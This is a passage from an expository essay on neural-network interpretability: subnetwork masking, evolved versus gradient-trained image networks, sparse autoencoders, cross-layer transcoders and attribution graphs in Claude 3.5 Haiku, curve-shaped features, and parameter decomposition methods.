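If *x* starts at 8 and *y* at 0, both networks produce 8, 4, 2, 1 for *x*, and *y* stays at 0. An observer would conclude from these outputs alone that the networks work the same way. But if we set *y* to 4 at the start, the first network still produces 8, 4, 2 for *x*, while the second produces 8, 6, 4.

The same study then measured how disturbances spread through a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks. The effects stayed comparatively local in tasks that called for an immediate reaction, but travelled along pathways that spanned the delay in memory tasks. These measurements reveal some of the network's internal organisation, but *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* acknowledges that finding out which motifs two tasks share still takes a detailed analysis of each task and phase.

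### Searching for subroutines

Lepori and colleagues looked for learned parts in the networks' weights. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In three of the images, one shape is inside another and touches it. In the fourth, at least one of these conditions fails. A network could solve this task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the results, or by comparing each image with a single template for "inside and touching".

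To find out which, they took these steps:

1. They trained a network on the full puzzle and then froze its weights.
2. They searched for a *mask*, a list that marks each weight as kept or set to zero, so that the remaining *subnetwork* judged only whether one shape was inside the other. The search favoured masks that kept few weights.
3. They gave the subnetwork puzzles in which the odd image failed only the "inside" condition, and others in which it failed only the "touching" condition.
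4. They reversed the mask, removing the subnetwork from the full network, and ran the same puzzles again.

If "inside" has its own weights, the subnetwork should do well on the first kind of puzzle and badly on the second, and the network without it should do the reverse. If the network uses a single template, removing the subnetwork should reduce performance on both kinds equally.

The researchers also paired each of these conditions with the number of shapes in the image. For language, they used sentences in which a verb or pronoun has to agree with an earlier noun, as in "the farmers the taxi driver loves are short". They report accuracy for 30 networks trained from scratch, 29 of which got at least 99.4% of the puzzles right. They left out vision transformers, a newer type of image network, because none of these learned the puzzles well enough.

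In all 16 combinations of network type, task and subroutine, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine than on the other one. After the subnetwork was removed, the difference between the two kinds of puzzle was significant in only eight combinations.

The second figure matters more. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the search on *untrained* networks, they could still find subnetworks that computed one subroutine and not the other, because choosing which of millions of random weights to keep is a kind of training. But removing these subnetworks also damaged the other subroutine, and the image networks' accuracy fell to chance. A successful mask therefore shows that the search can build a subroutine from the network's weights, but only ablation can show that the network was using it.

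The clearest success came from ResNet50, a standard image network, which had separable subroutines for "inside" and number on puzzles that combined the two. When the puzzles combined number with "touching", the networks kept "touching" separate but handled number more diffusely. On puzzles that combined "inside" with "touching", ResNet50's results did not differ significantly from those of untrained networks. Pretraining on general text made the language networks more consistently modular, but comparable pretraining made no clear difference to the image networks.

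In two of the three networks, the subnetwork for "touching" in the number puzzles contained 31% to 42% of the weights that the search covered, while the subnetworks for number contained 0.8% to 2.5%. These counts come from Lepori and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the "touching" subnetwork as small. A part can evidently be large and still be separable, and a small set of weights can compute something that the network also computes elsewhere.

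The choice of search settings is another reason for caution. For each network and subroutine, the researchers tried up to 24 settings and kept the one that produced the largest difference after ablation, provided that the subnetwork worked. This favours finding modularity, even though they chose the settings on separate validation puzzles. They tested the untrained networks with settings chosen for the trained ones, so the untrained networks didn't have the same chance to produce a large difference. A fairer control would repeat the whole search for each untrained network.

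Even so, the successful ablations are direct evidence against Ramsey's claim that no group of weights stands for a step. The disposition objection is harder to answer with masks, because the weights for "inside" may only dispose the network to produce an activation that a later step takes as input. That activation would be a clear task-decomposed representation, but Lepori and colleagues didn't look for it.

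They also didn't move a subnetwork to another task. They cite a 2021 study by Csordás and colleagues, who found different subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained to do both. But subnetworks that solved one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on other portions, so the networks seemed not to reuse them. This negative result may depend on what the researchers looked for, since they didn't search for a general operation such as "repeat", which many of the problems share.

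### Two networks that draw the same skull

Lepori and colleagues studied only networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the error. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared such networks with others produced by a very different process.

Their networks draw pictures. Each one takes a pixel's position (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every position produces a complete image. Because there are so few inputs, a viewer can also plot what each hidden unit does at every position and inspect the whole network unit by unit.

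The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation with random changes to the weights and connections. Over many generations, one line of descent led to a picture of a skull, though nobody had set a target.

Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered one that does exactly the same computation. They then trained the same layers, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to copy the skull at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels. The copy looks identical to the original.

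The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The entire evolved network has only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output.

Kumar and colleagues next changed single weights gradually and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained networks distorted the pictures in ways with no evident meaning. They call the trained networks' organisation *fractured*, because the network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms, and *entangled*,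 because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

### Why the output can't tell them apart

A picture with a single row of five pixels shows how this is possible. Let *x* run from −2 on the left to 2 on the right, and suppose the brightness should be 6, 3, 0, 3, 6. Two networks can produce it:

- The first has one hidden unit that computes the distance from the centre, and an output weight of 3.
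- The second has one hidden unit for the left half and another for the right half, each with its own output weight of 3.

The two networks give the same output at every position, so no test of their output can distinguish them. But if we raise one output weight from 3 to 4, the first network produces 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, and the second produces 8, 4, 0, 3, 6 or its mirror image. In the first network, everything after the hidden unit depends only on distance, so no later change can break the symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes the general case, in which two representations are equivalent to an observer but respond differently to interventions.

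The example also shows that a fractured representation can still have parts. The second network has a part for each side, so it would be the better choice for brightening only the left half, but it has no single weight for the brightness of the whole picture.

However, raising both output weights by the same amount gives 8, 4, 0, 4, 8 again, so the network does have a suitable direction. The network trained by gradient descent to copy the skull might likewise have meaningful directions that can't be found by changing one weight at a time. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They redrew the copy's hidden activity along its main directions of variation, which made it look slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. They also changed the weights in random directions, and found that the evolved skull still varied sensibly while the copy still lost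 its structure.

Testing random directions is a poor way to find a useful one. In the five-pixel network, only changes that affect both output weights equally keep the picture symmetric, and a random change almost never does that. In a layer with many more weights, a random change is even less likely to find a useful combination. Similarly, linear probes failed to recover Othello-GPT's board until someone tried the labels "mine" and "yours". The second check shows that the evolved network is much more robust than the copy, but it can't rule out usable parts in the copy. Kumar and colleagues accept that an exhaustive study would have to consider every other transformation.

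### How far the skull generalises

The evolved network also had the advantage of being bred for how its pictures respond to random changes, which has little to do with representing skulls. Picbreeder's users chose among pictures produced by random changes to a network, so a network whose pictures were spoiled by every change would have had few attractive descendants. Generations of breeding therefore favoured networks in which small changes have pleasing effects, and Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work on Picbreeder that found this. The copy was trained only to match one picture, regardless of how that picture would change if its weights did.

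The order in which features evolved also matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, so later features were built on top of it. A 2011 experiment suggests that the lack of a target was important too. When the same evolutionary method had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image, it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. The problem may therefore come less from gradient descent than from training for a single fixed result.

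The comparison covers three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and relies mostly on looking at the images. The researchers chose which weight changes to display, although they published all of them. They found the same disorder when they replaced the unusual activation functions with a standard one. But a network trained on one picture can reproduce it without learning that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a unified representation might emerge from training on two, four, eight or many more skulls.

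They also suspect that large language models have the same flaw. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time it gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They regard this as clear evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for adding different things. It could equally have one mechanism that receives less reliable input when the words are about animals. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but they acknowledge that this could be because its internal organisation improved or because it simply covers more cases. If different networks can produce identical images of a skull, then right and wrong answers are both weak evidence about how a language model works internally.

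Direct interventions on other networks don't support the claim that gradient descent generally produces fractured representations. Gradient descent also produced the circles that add numbers, the editable Othello board and the shared ring attractor. Kumar and colleagues cite Othello-GPT as a case of fractured heuristics, which may be a fair description of the rules that update the board but not of how the network represents the squares. In the addition network, weight decay removed the memorised answers and left the general method, whereas the reported training details for the skull network include no such pressure towards simplicity. Gradient descent can evidently produce either kind of organisation, so researchers who split a network's weights into components can't assume that a network that performs well has a modular structure.

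## Splitting activations into features and circuits

The researchers who edited Othello-GPT knew to look for the board's 64 squares. Researchers have no such list for a language model, so they have built tools that search its activations for parts without specifying those parts in advance.

Most *neurons*, or hidden units, in a language model are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Single neurons are therefore poor candidates for features, though they are the obvious ones. One likely cause of polysemanticity is superposition.

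Suppose two neurons represent three properties of a text along these directions:

- poetry: (1, 0)
- Texas: (0, 1)
- law: (0.6, 0.8)

If law is present at strength 5, the activations are (3, 4). But the first neuron would also have the value 3 if poetry were present at strength 3. We can't interpret either neuron by itself, although each direction has a clear meaning.

### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

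A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that tries to recover such directions from a large sample of activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large *dictionary*. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define it as follows:

z = ReLU(xW), and the reconstruction of x is zD

Here x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The result, z, has one number for each dictionary entry. Each row of D is a direction of length one, and zD adds up these directions in the amounts that z specifies. Training adjusts W and D to make this loss as small as possible:

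‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty on activity in z, such as the sum of its entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions instead limit how many entries can be active at once.

With our three directions as the dictionary, the autoencoder can reconstruct (3, 4) exactly as poetry at 3 plus Texas at 4, or as law at 5. The penalty is 7 for poetry plus Texas and 5 for law, so the loss is lower if the autoencoder uses law. That would be a mistake if the text were a poem about Texas. The method therefore depends on the assumption that most texts involve only a few of the many properties a model can represent.

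Researchers use the word *feature* both for a dictionary entry and for the property it stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends separating the two with the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content". From here on, a feature is the dictionary entry, the vehicle, and its label is a hypothesis about its content. Researchers usually choose the label by looking at texts in which the feature is active.

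An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computes the next activations from them. Researchers use a *transcoder* for that. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe it as a substitute for a block of hidden units, with many more units than the original but only a few active at a time. It takes the same input as the block and learns to predict the block's output.

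Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For layer *n*:

- feature activity: aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)
- predicted output: ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

Eₙ is the table of weights through which the features read the activations xₙ, and D₁ₙ is the table through which the features of layer 1 write to layer *n*. JumpReLU keeps a total if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. If yₙ is the real output of the block, the training loss is

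sum over layers of ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

In the second term, ‖Dᵢ‖ is the overall size of the weights through which feature *i* writes, and *c* is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On average, 235 features are active per token. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the researchers replaced all the blocks of hidden units with a transcoder of 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

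### From features to a graph

A transcoder that changes half of the answers is a poor replacement for a model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study, and then draw an *attribution graph* of how the features affect one another:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record how much attention copies from each token to each later one. They then hold these proportions fixed, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations.
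2. They replace the blocks of hidden units with the transcoder and add an *error node* wherever the two differ. The error node supplies exactly what the transcoder gets wrong, so the answer is the same as the original model's.
3. They calculate the strength of each connection. If feature *s* has activity *a* and connects to feature *t* with weight *w*, the strength is *a* × *w*.
4. They remove the connections and features that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features while losing only about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
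5. They group features with related meanings by hand.

The inputs a feature receives through its connections add up to its total before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, a feature for Texas receives 3 × 2 = 6 from a feature for Dallas, 2 × 0.5 = 1 from a feature for states, and −1 from an error node. Its total is 6, almost all of it from the Dallas feature.

An error node has no label and no incoming connections, so nobody can trace where its contribution comes from. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show what had triggered the refusal.

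Fixing the attention proportions also hides part of the computation. When the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied information from option B, but not why it attended to that option, which is the interesting part.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Researchers at several organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs.

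### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In one of the published successes, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

According to the graph, the model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and through direct connections from Dallas. On the route through Texas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capitals as the next word. This group and the Texas features together promote "Austin".

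If the longer path is real, the activity of the Texas features is a task-decomposed representation, because the step that finds the state produces it and the step that finds the capital uses it as an input. Ramsey's disposition objection is weak here, as it is for the squares in Othello-GPT.

The evidence for part reading is good for the group of features but weaker for each feature in it. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, so "Texas" is only part of its content. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features involved in addition when they compared each feature's activity with every possible pair of numbers. They had taken one feature to mean that the sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic descriptions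 can also be wrong for features that track a position in a line of text.

To test for separate effects, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" reduced "say a capital" but not Texas. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

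The changes in the answers are better evidence than the changes in the features, because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity, which is a stronger change than removing them. The results therefore show that each group has the right kind of influence, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

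To test recombination, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". An activation from one prompt had thus combined with the request for a capital in another. By contrast, a fact that ROME writes into a model's weights often fails to combine with the model's other facts.

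This was a fairly easy test, since the two prompts differ by only one word. Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger push to change the answer, which suggests that the step from state to capital doesn't work equally well for every kind of place. Features that help the model add numbers in arithmetic problems are also active in very different texts that require addition, which is some evidence of wider reuse.

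### Steps that a transcoder can hide

A transcoder can predict a model's activations correctly without computing them the way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a toy network of logical operations whose workings the researchers knew in advance. A cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the network's behaviour but hid its intermediate steps.

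This can happen because an early feature can write directly to every later layer, including supplying what an intermediate feature would have supplied. The intermediate feature then isn't needed. Leaving it out makes the description sparser, and the paper finds that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage this omission. It also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

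Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". With single-layer transcoders, the graph contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark then reinforced each other over several layers. With a cross-layer transcoder, the chain shrank to features in the first layer, and the graph did not show the mutual reinforcement.

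This fault removes steps rather than adding them, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step, which the swap to California supports independently. It gives more reason to doubt the direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues interpret these as a shortcut in the model, but the transcoder may have created some of them by skipping over Texas.

More general tests of the graphs are moderately encouraging. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and measured the change in another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also found that the transcoder and the original model responded similarly to the same disturbance one layer later but increasingly differently after that, so the graphs are more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

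### Texas, or texts about Texas?

Williams and colleagues point out that explaining a model by its features means explaining it by representations, because a feature is supposed to carry information about something outside the model, and the model is supposed to use that information to produce suitable behaviour. It is less clear what a feature in a language model carries information about.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, considers whether theories of representation in animals can apply to these networks. On most of these theories, an inner state represents something because it is causally linked to that thing and evolved to carry information about it. For example, flies cause activity in a frog's brain, and frogs that detected flies left more descendants. A language model differs on both counts, because its only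 input is text that people wrote and it was shaped by training instead of natural selection.

The abstract describes three options. The first is that the existing theories apply as they stand, which it describes as unpromising. The second is that they apply after two changes, so that indirect links through human writing and selection by training are enough. This is plausible, but the states might then represent only how people represent the world. The third is that language models need a completely different theory, which nobody has supplied and which might turn out to be the same as the second option.

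The Dallas experiment doesn't show whether the features represent the states themselves or the way people write about them. Swapping the Texas features for California ones would produce "Sacramento" in either case. The experiment still supports a task-decomposed representation, because the second step uses the output of the first under both interpretations.

### How finely to divide

Another difficulty is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that were each active on some. Larger dictionaries had more specialised features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In a related problem, *feature absorption*, a general feature isn't active on some inputs because specialised features are active on them instead. For example,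 a feature for US cities might be active on all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

The penalty on activity can cause splitting even when the model combines simple parts. Suppose a model represents red as (1, 0) and circles as (0, 1), so that a strong red circle gives (3, 4). A dictionary with an extra entry for red circles, (0.6, 0.8), can describe this activation with one feature at 5 instead of two at 3 and 4, which lowers the penalty.

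Williams and colleagues reply that splitting is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. They argue that we should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may need different decompositions.

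This is a good answer when one dictionary describes the same thing as another in finer detail. A researcher may want one feature for dogs or a separate feature for each breed, and both could be correct. But some decompositions are worse for every purpose that involves new combinations. A dictionary for three colours and three shapes could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each coloured shape. If the sample of activations contained no green triangles, the nine-feature dictionary would have only eight features and no way to describe a green triangle, whereas the six-feature dictionary could combine "green" and "triangle". The recombination test therefore gives a reason to prefer the six-feature dictionary, if the model does combine colours and shapes in this way.

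Ameisen and colleagues deal with feature splitting by grouping features by hand. The "Texas" that passed the tests was one of these groups, so the unit that works as a part in the Dallas case is larger than a single transcoder feature.

### Curves cut into pieces

Grouping is harder when the features are pieces of a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model's input tokens don't include their character counts, so to predict a line break, it must work out how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

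The researchers found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far. One might be active between about 35 and 55 characters, and the next between 45 and 65. They also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. Each of the ten features covers a stretch of this curve, much as a place cell in a rat's brain covers a stretch of a track.

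The model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for a line of 42 characters with those for other character counts changed whether the model broke the line.

To detect the end of a line, the model compares this curve with a similar one for the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A simplified version shows why the shape matters. Put a count of *c* characters at an angle of 2*c* degrees on a circle, and a width of *w* at 2*w* degrees. If a head turns every count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product of the two points is

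cos(2*w* − 2*c* − 10°)

This reaches its maximum of 1 whenever five characters remain, such as at 45 out of 50 or 95 out of 100. At 20 out of 120 it is −0.98. If the model stored the two quantities as plain numbers and multiplied them, 45 × 50 would give 2,250 and 20 × 120 would give 2,400, so a large product wouldn't mean that the line was nearly full.

The rotation works only because the points are in the right order and at the right distances. If the points for 20 and 45 characters were swapped, the head would signal the end of a 50-character line after only 20 characters. By Artiga's standard, this dependence makes the simplified circle a map-like representation, like the circle in the modular addition network. The real curve is more complicated, but the real heads also depend on its shape to line up the two curves.

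The curve is also part of a step-by-step process in which the line-break circuit passes map-like values from one step to the next. Several heads, each with a different rotation, together estimate how many characters remain. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can roughly separate the words that fit from those that don't.

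Even the worry about Texas is less serious here, because the curve represents something in the text itself. The model processed lines of text throughout training, and keeping track of their length helped it predict them.

Ten features can describe the curve quite accurately, because two or three neighbouring features are active at a time and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, but they say the features carry a "complexity tax". If ten features cover the counts and another ten cover the widths, describing how one head compares them takes up to 100 weights. The geometric description needs one rotation, and it explains why those 100 weights form a pattern.

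So part of the curve can still work without the rest. If only the stretch for counts from 30 to 60 remained, the same rotation would still line it up with the right widths. A list of separate features leaves out the arrangement that makes one rotation work for all of them.

The days of the week form a circle in the activations of several language models, as Engels and colleagues described in 2024. An autoencoder could describe this circle with a few features that together span its plane and are active for every day, or with a separate feature for each day. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders often divide curves less neatly. In Llama 3.1 8B, five kinds of autoencoder did something in between, spreading curves over many overlapping features, far more than the number of dimensions the curves occupy. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the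 decade.

This may explain two common complaints about autoencoders. Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different features, perhaps because there are many ways to divide up the same curve. And changing a single feature often has poor results, because it pushes the activations off the curve. The character count seems to avoid the first problem, since dictionaries of different sizes divided it in much the same places. Unlike a circle of weekdays, a line of text has a starting point, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest provides a fixed point for the division.

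Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political leaning, and revealed an unexpected one for how imprecise a scientific measurement is. But they call it a workaround, because many features respond to several things, which makes the groups less distinct.

### Walking round the week

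In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves affect a model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each correct answer. They then replaced the activations with points along two paths from one day's average to another's, a curve fitted through all seven averages and a straight line.

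The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. On a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint between them is only 22% as far from the centre as either day. The midpoint's direction is between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it gives only weak evidence for them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar difference when researchers steered a model's predictions about a range of numbers.

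Distances in the two spaces also matched. For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between the model's answer probabilities along a path through its usual outputs. This distance had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the activation curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distance. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

These results show that the points between the averages are meaningful and that a straight line approximates them poorly. They are weaker evidence that the model *uses* the shape. The curve passes through the model's own activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it would produce those answers in order even if later layers looked up each day separately. A second experiment, which searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers, adds a little support because the resulting path followed the same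 curve. The line-break heads are still better evidence, because one operation there depends on the relations along the whole curve.

### Knowledge without a feature

Some of what a model has learned may not correspond to any feature, however large the dictionary. In *Styles of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the assumption that computation requires representation. He argued that a system can have complex dispositions that don't break down into represented rules or facts.

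A list of all the features in a chess program can leave out how the program chooses its moves. The program may represent the board internally, as Othello-GPT does for Othello, but it still has to find a move. It might look up a represented rule for how knights move, but some process must then apply that rule, and at some point a process must run without looking up another rule. The program may also choose a move because a search through 200 further moves favoured it, in which case no single state contains the reason.

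The Dallas graph seems to contain an example. It has features for Texas, capitals and Austin, but Lindsey and colleagues describe none for the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. That fact lies in the connections between features, much as the modular addition network's rule for adding lies in its weights rather than its activations. Dennett would call this tacit representation, while Ramsey would call it only a disposition.

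Some rules, however, do have their own feature. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5, like one line of an addition table. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether an item of knowledge has its own feature.

The connections between features can also be informative. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, and that these connections are the same for every prompt. They found most connections outside arithmetic hard to interpret. The connections also come from the transcoder's weights, and the transcoder may work differently from the model. Finding the fact about Austin in the model itself would require splitting the model's own weights.

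## Splitting weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* tries to write a network's weights as a sum of components such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. This is the most direct test of the separability objection, because no such sum would exist if the network's knowledge were inseparably spread over all its weights.

The small memory with weights (2, −1) is an example. The table lists each component's contribution to the memory's two answers, 1 and 3, for two of the possible splits.

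| Components | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, −1) | 2 and −1 | 2 and 1 |
| (½, ½) and (1½, −1½) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 3 |

The second split is the only split into two components in which each answer needs just one component. A computer could therefore find this useful split by searching for the one that needs the fewest components per input, without being told which input carries which item.

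### Faithful, minimal and simple

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) sets three requirements for components. They should be *faithful*, so that they add up to the original weights. They should be *minimal*, so that the network uses as few as possible for each input. And each should be *simple*, with as little computational machinery as possible. Without the simplicity requirement, we could treat (2, −1) as a single component, which would be faithful and use only one component per input.

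A component can be spread widely over the network. Suppose a network stores the knowledge that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single direction in weight space still carries this knowledge. Removing that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact. They agree with Ramsey that knowledge is spread out, but argue that it can still be separated.

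Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, adjusts the components P₁, P₂ and so on to reduce three losses:

- faithfulness: the mean squared difference between the original weights and P₁ + P₂ + …
- minimality: the difference between the network's output and the output of only the *k* components that matter most for the input
- simplicity: the sum of σᵖ over the active components, with *p* between 0 and 1

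The σ's are *singular values*. Any table of weights is a sum of rank-one tables at right angles to each other, and the singular values are the sizes of these tables. When *p* is below 1, the penalty is smaller for a few large values than for many small ones, so minimizing it tends to produce components of low rank.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. However, each component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components take a hundred times the memory. Researchers must also choose *k* in advance, though they don't know how many components an input to a real network should use.

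### Five features in two dimensions

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by building each table of weights from rank-one pieces, which they call *subcomponents*:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

These are the same outer products that can store facts in a memory. V is the pattern of activations that a subcomponent responds to, and U is the pattern it adds to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

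Their method also replaces the fixed *k*. For each input, a small trained network gives every subcomponent a *causal importance*, *g*, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on, and the output should stay the same wherever it ends up. The total loss is

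faithfulness + β₁ × output error + β₂ × output error with one layer masked at a time + β₃ × sum of gᵖ

The last term pushes every importance towards 0, while the output errors keep it high for subcomponents that the network needs.

Random partial removal is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so they might seem irrelevant. But removing only one changes the output by 5, so both count as important under random removal.

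Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a well-known toy model of superposition. It takes in five numbers, most of them usually zero, squeezes them into two hidden values and tries to recover the original five:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each of the five columns of W is the direction that stands for one feature in the two-dimensional hidden space. In a simplified version, the columns have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, and every bias in *b* is −0.309. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the network computes the following:

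| Feature | Total | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |

(Longer columns could bring the first output up to 1.) If we remove all or part of any of the other four columns, the totals for those features move towards zero and none rises above 0.309, so their outputs stay at 0. Removing the first column makes the first output 0, which is wrong. So the network needs only the first column for this input.

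Splitting the same weights by hidden unit would give only two parts, each involved in at least four of the five features. The separability objection arises from this situation, which splitting by column avoids.

The method found the columns of W without being given them. It started with 20 subcomponents, and 15 of them shrank to almost nothing. The other five matched the columns almost exactly in direction, with a similarity of 1.000, and averaged 99.3% of the columns' length. The older method's components had only about 90% of the right length.

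### Searching for the most damaging removal

When a network has thousands of subcomponents, random masks rarely produce the combinations that matter most. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the worst ones. At each training step, the search adjusts the masks of the unimportant subcomponents to damage the output as much as possible, and training then changes the decomposition to limit the damage. They call this *adversarial parameter decomposition*. Its loss has five terms:

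β₁ × error under the worst masks found + β₂ × error under random masks + β₃ × importance + β₄ × frequency + β₅ × size of the remainder

The remainder is the part of the original weights that the subcomponents don't capture. The method treats it as unimportant for every input, so removing it should also leave the output largely unchanged.

The frequency term is a new simplicity requirement, since a rank-one piece isn't always simple. The weights (2, −1) already form a rank-one table, so the importance term alone gives no reason to split them. For each subcomponent, the frequency term is

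average of gᵖ × log₂(1 + total of gᵖ over the batch)

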